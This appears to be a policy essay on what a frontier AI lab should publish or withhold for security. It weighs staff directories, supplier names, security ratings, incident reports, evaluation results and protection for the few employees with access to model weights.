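Journalists, researchers and people reporting a danger must be able to reach the lab, but they rarely need an employee's direct line. A switchboard number and shared mailboxes for the press, security reports and safety concerns would serve nearly all of them. These routes still carry some risk. MITRE records that two hacking groups used contact forms on victims' websites, one to generate phishing emails and the other to direct people to web addresses it controlled. Staff who open these messages should therefore use accounts with no access to anything valuable.

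Hiding the lab's email address pattern achieves less than hiding a phone number, because anyone who has received one message from the lab can probably guess everyone else's address. The lab should publish its official domain so that outsiders can use it to spot impostors. It should also adopt the anti-spoofing controls that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, which help receiving systems reject messages that falsely use that domain. These controls do not stop an attacker who uses a free email account or a similar-looking domain.

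Direct phone numbers are riskier to publish now that an attacker can imitate a colleague's voice. Professional Security's *Security guidance for Parliament* relays an NPSA warning that a call or message apparently from a colleague may be a deepfake. If a lab puts a recorded talk and a direct number on the same page, an impostor can find both a voice to copy and a number to call there.

Job adverts can reveal much more than the employer intends. The Home Office's *Controlling Your Exposure* (2019), a guide for British government departments, found that some adverts provide "a concerning amount of information" about which systems an organisation has and how it uses them. Technical forums and invitations for suppliers to bid can do the same.

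A job advert can show outsiders whether a lab is hiring for safety or security without naming the products the lab uses. The lab can ask for experience with "identity management software" and name the product at a late interview. This gives only a little protection, because current employees may list the product on their own profiles. It also does little harm, since the lab may miss only a few specialists who search for jobs by product.

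Supplier lists are harder to judge because some suppliers are mainly of interest to attackers, while others matter to the public. The Home Office includes suppliers' names among the assets that departments should look for online. The company that runs the lab's help desk or login system is a good target for an impostor, and the public learns almost nothing from its name. Outsiders do need to know who audits and evaluates the lab so they can check for conflicts of interest. A lab's use of large cloud providers is hard to hide, and naming them shows which companies the lab depends on.

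Data suppliers are the most disputed case. Contractors at some of Anthropic's suppliers gained access to a powerful model, which suggests that attackers might target such companies. But journalists and labour groups need the companies' names to investigate how they treat workers or handle dangerous material. The lab should probably name its main data suppliers and give their staff as little access as possible. Advocates of restriction would withhold the names until the lab had tightened access.

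The lab must also pay attention to what its partners, contractors and suppliers reveal about it online, as the National Cyber Security Centre advises. If the help-desk company lists the lab as a customer on its website, an attacker can still find the relationship even if the lab removes the company's name from its own site. The lab could put a confidentiality term in the contract, though this may come too late if the supplier has already advertised the relationship.

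### Security, incidents and test results

This lab would be the first to publish its security level on RAND's scale and say who verified it. Outsiders could compare the rating with the lab's promises and with the value of its models. An attacker would learn roughly how much effort the lab had prepared for. For example, a crime syndicate would learn from an SL2 rating that the defences were not meant to stop groups like it.

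This is the strongest objection advocates of restriction have to publishing any item on the list, and it applies only if the level is low. But if a lab published only its good ratings, readers and attackers would soon treat silence as a bad rating. The lab should publish the overall level, the date, the systems covered and the verifier's name, and share the list of failed controls only with the verifier and the regulator. If the lab can quickly close the gap left by a failed control, it could delay the announcement by a fixed period, such as three months. Publishing the level but not the failed controls follows the pattern of CPNI's hardest targets, which showed that they had security without explaining it in detail. However, CPNI did not test whether admitting to a mediocre level attracts attackers, so this verdict is less certain than the others.

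Past incidents show outsiders how a lab behaves when something goes wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites OpenAI's 2023 forum breach as one of the incidents that concerned lawmakers. They could not have raised concerns about the breach while it was secret.

An account of an incident is most useful to attackers before the lab has fixed the weakness. Afterwards, the lab can publish a summary of when the intrusion happened, what the intruder reached and what the lab changed, without naming the employee who made the mistake. A lab could still delay publication indefinitely by claiming that its investigation was incomplete. A deadline of, say, 90 days after containment would prevent this, and the regulator could grant extensions. People will still disagree about minor incidents. Publishing every blocked phishing email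 would be pointless, but if a lab alone decides which incidents are serious, it may apply the standard OpenAI used in 2023.

Safety evaluation results are the most valuable item to the public and the least useful to an impostor, so the lab should publish them, including failures. It should show prompts that defeat its safeguards, and instructions that would help someone build a weapon, only to vetted evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argue that security concerns should not impede outside evaluation that is critical to safety. They recommend a shared vocabulary for levels of access, so that a lab and an evaluator can agree on what the evaluator will see.

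Published results can still help rivals, since benchmark scores may let outsiders partly infer a new model's design, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. This is a better reason to withhold a detailed breakdown than to hide whether the model passed. The three positions still disagree most here, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report showed. Advocates of openness want the evidence published, advocates of restriction fear that it would speed up competitors, and advocates of tiered disclosure would give it to people whom the public must then trust.

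### What a lab cannot take back

When a lab is unsure whether to publish an item, it should wait, because it can still publish the item later but can't reliably withdraw it once it is public. CPNI's *My Digital Footprint* warns that something an employee shares online can stay there forever, outside their control. Web archives and search engines may keep old staff pages, and an attacker may have saved a copy. The lab should also set a date for deciding, so that the delay does not become permanent.

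Removing only the sensitive pages can reveal which ones are sensitive. If a lab has public profiles of all 2,000 employees and deletes those of the 30 with access to model weights, anyone can identify the 30 by comparing the new site with an archived copy. The lab would do better to shorten every profile in the same way, or to remove all profiles below senior leadership at once.

A lab can make some leaked facts obsolete by replacing a phone number, switching help-desk suppliers or reassigning access to the weights. It can't change an engineer's voice, face or field of expertise, so it should think longer before publishing those.

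The lab has even less control over what other people publish. NPSA's *My Digital Footprint* (2015) notes that other people also add to an employee's digital footprint. For a researcher, these might include co-authors, conference organisers and a former university. The lab can explain the risk, suggest wording for profiles and help staff ask for corrections, but it should not spy on them. The Home Office encourages departments to help employees manage what they reveal, but warns against invasive monitoring. It also recommends hiring an outside firm at least once a year to assess what the organisation exposes online.

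Former employees add to the problem every year. If 15% of staff leave each year and are all replaced, the lab will have about 1,500 former employees after five years, including about 22 who once had access to the weights. Their profiles may still describe what they did there. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a formal exit procedure in which the lab cancels access, recovers devices, confirms that departing employees have returned or deleted data in personal accounts, and reminds them what they must keep secret. The lab should tell them just as clearly that they may still report dangers to a regulator, because an agreement that seems to forbid this would protect the lab from criticism as well as spying.

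### Protecting thirty people instead of hiding 2,000

Even the list of 30 is unlikely to stay secret. Suppose each person on it has a 10% chance of being identifiable from a profile, a talk or a remark by a former colleague. An attacker could then expect to identify three people, and if the chances are independent, the probability that all 30 stay hidden is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Withholding the names is still worthwhile because finding three people takes longer than reading a list, but the lab's defences must also work against an attacker who has found them.

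Strong protection is affordable if it is limited to a small group. A budget of $600,000 a year comes to $300 for each of 2,000 employees, or $20,000 for each of the 30. The larger sum could pay for removing home addresses from data brokers' listings, a security adviser on call at all hours, and in-person identity checks before any account reset. The Home Office guide notes that attackers may single out people who are very senior, highly technical or have high clearance. It describes specialised protection for them as too advanced for most government departments, but the Bank of England was already providing it, and a frontier lab has at least as good a reason to do so.

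Hiding the names of most employees would harm the public more, and protect the lab less, than hiding a few. Even if a lab deleted its staff page, recruiters could still find most employees on networking sites. CPNI's *Think before you link* warns that malicious profiles on these sites approach people who say they have access to sensitive technology or research. Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* reports that MI5 counted more than 10,000 such approaches to UK nationals over five years, and says the figure was probably conservative.

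The lab can also make each of the 30 less useful to an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe administrative access that expires automatically when a particular task ends. If each of the 30 needs the weights for four hours in a 40-hour week, only three will have access at a typical moment. An attacker who takes over one of the other 27 accounts must wait or invent a reason to request access, which gives the lab a chance to notice. For the most sensitive material, a lab at ISL4 would also require two people to act together, so a bribed employee would need an accomplice.

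The protected group must include everyone who can give access to someone else. A help-desk worker who can reset an engineer's login, or an administrator who can add a name to the list, is as useful to an impostor as the engineer. If ten people can do this, the lab has 40 to protect, which is still only 2% of its staff.

Stronger technical defences will not end the danger to these people. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* observes that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as organisations improve their physical and information security. The 40 are therefore more likely to be offered money or threatened once the lab has made their accounts hard to steal. They need a manager or adviser they can tell about a debt, a suspicious friendship or a foolish mistake without expecting to lose their jobs, because a spy can use anything they feel they must hide.

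This approach works less well for algorithmic insights, because hundreds of the lab's researchers may each know part of a valuable method, and the lab can't give all of them a personal security adviser. The case for withholding names is strongest where only a few researchers know the whole method.
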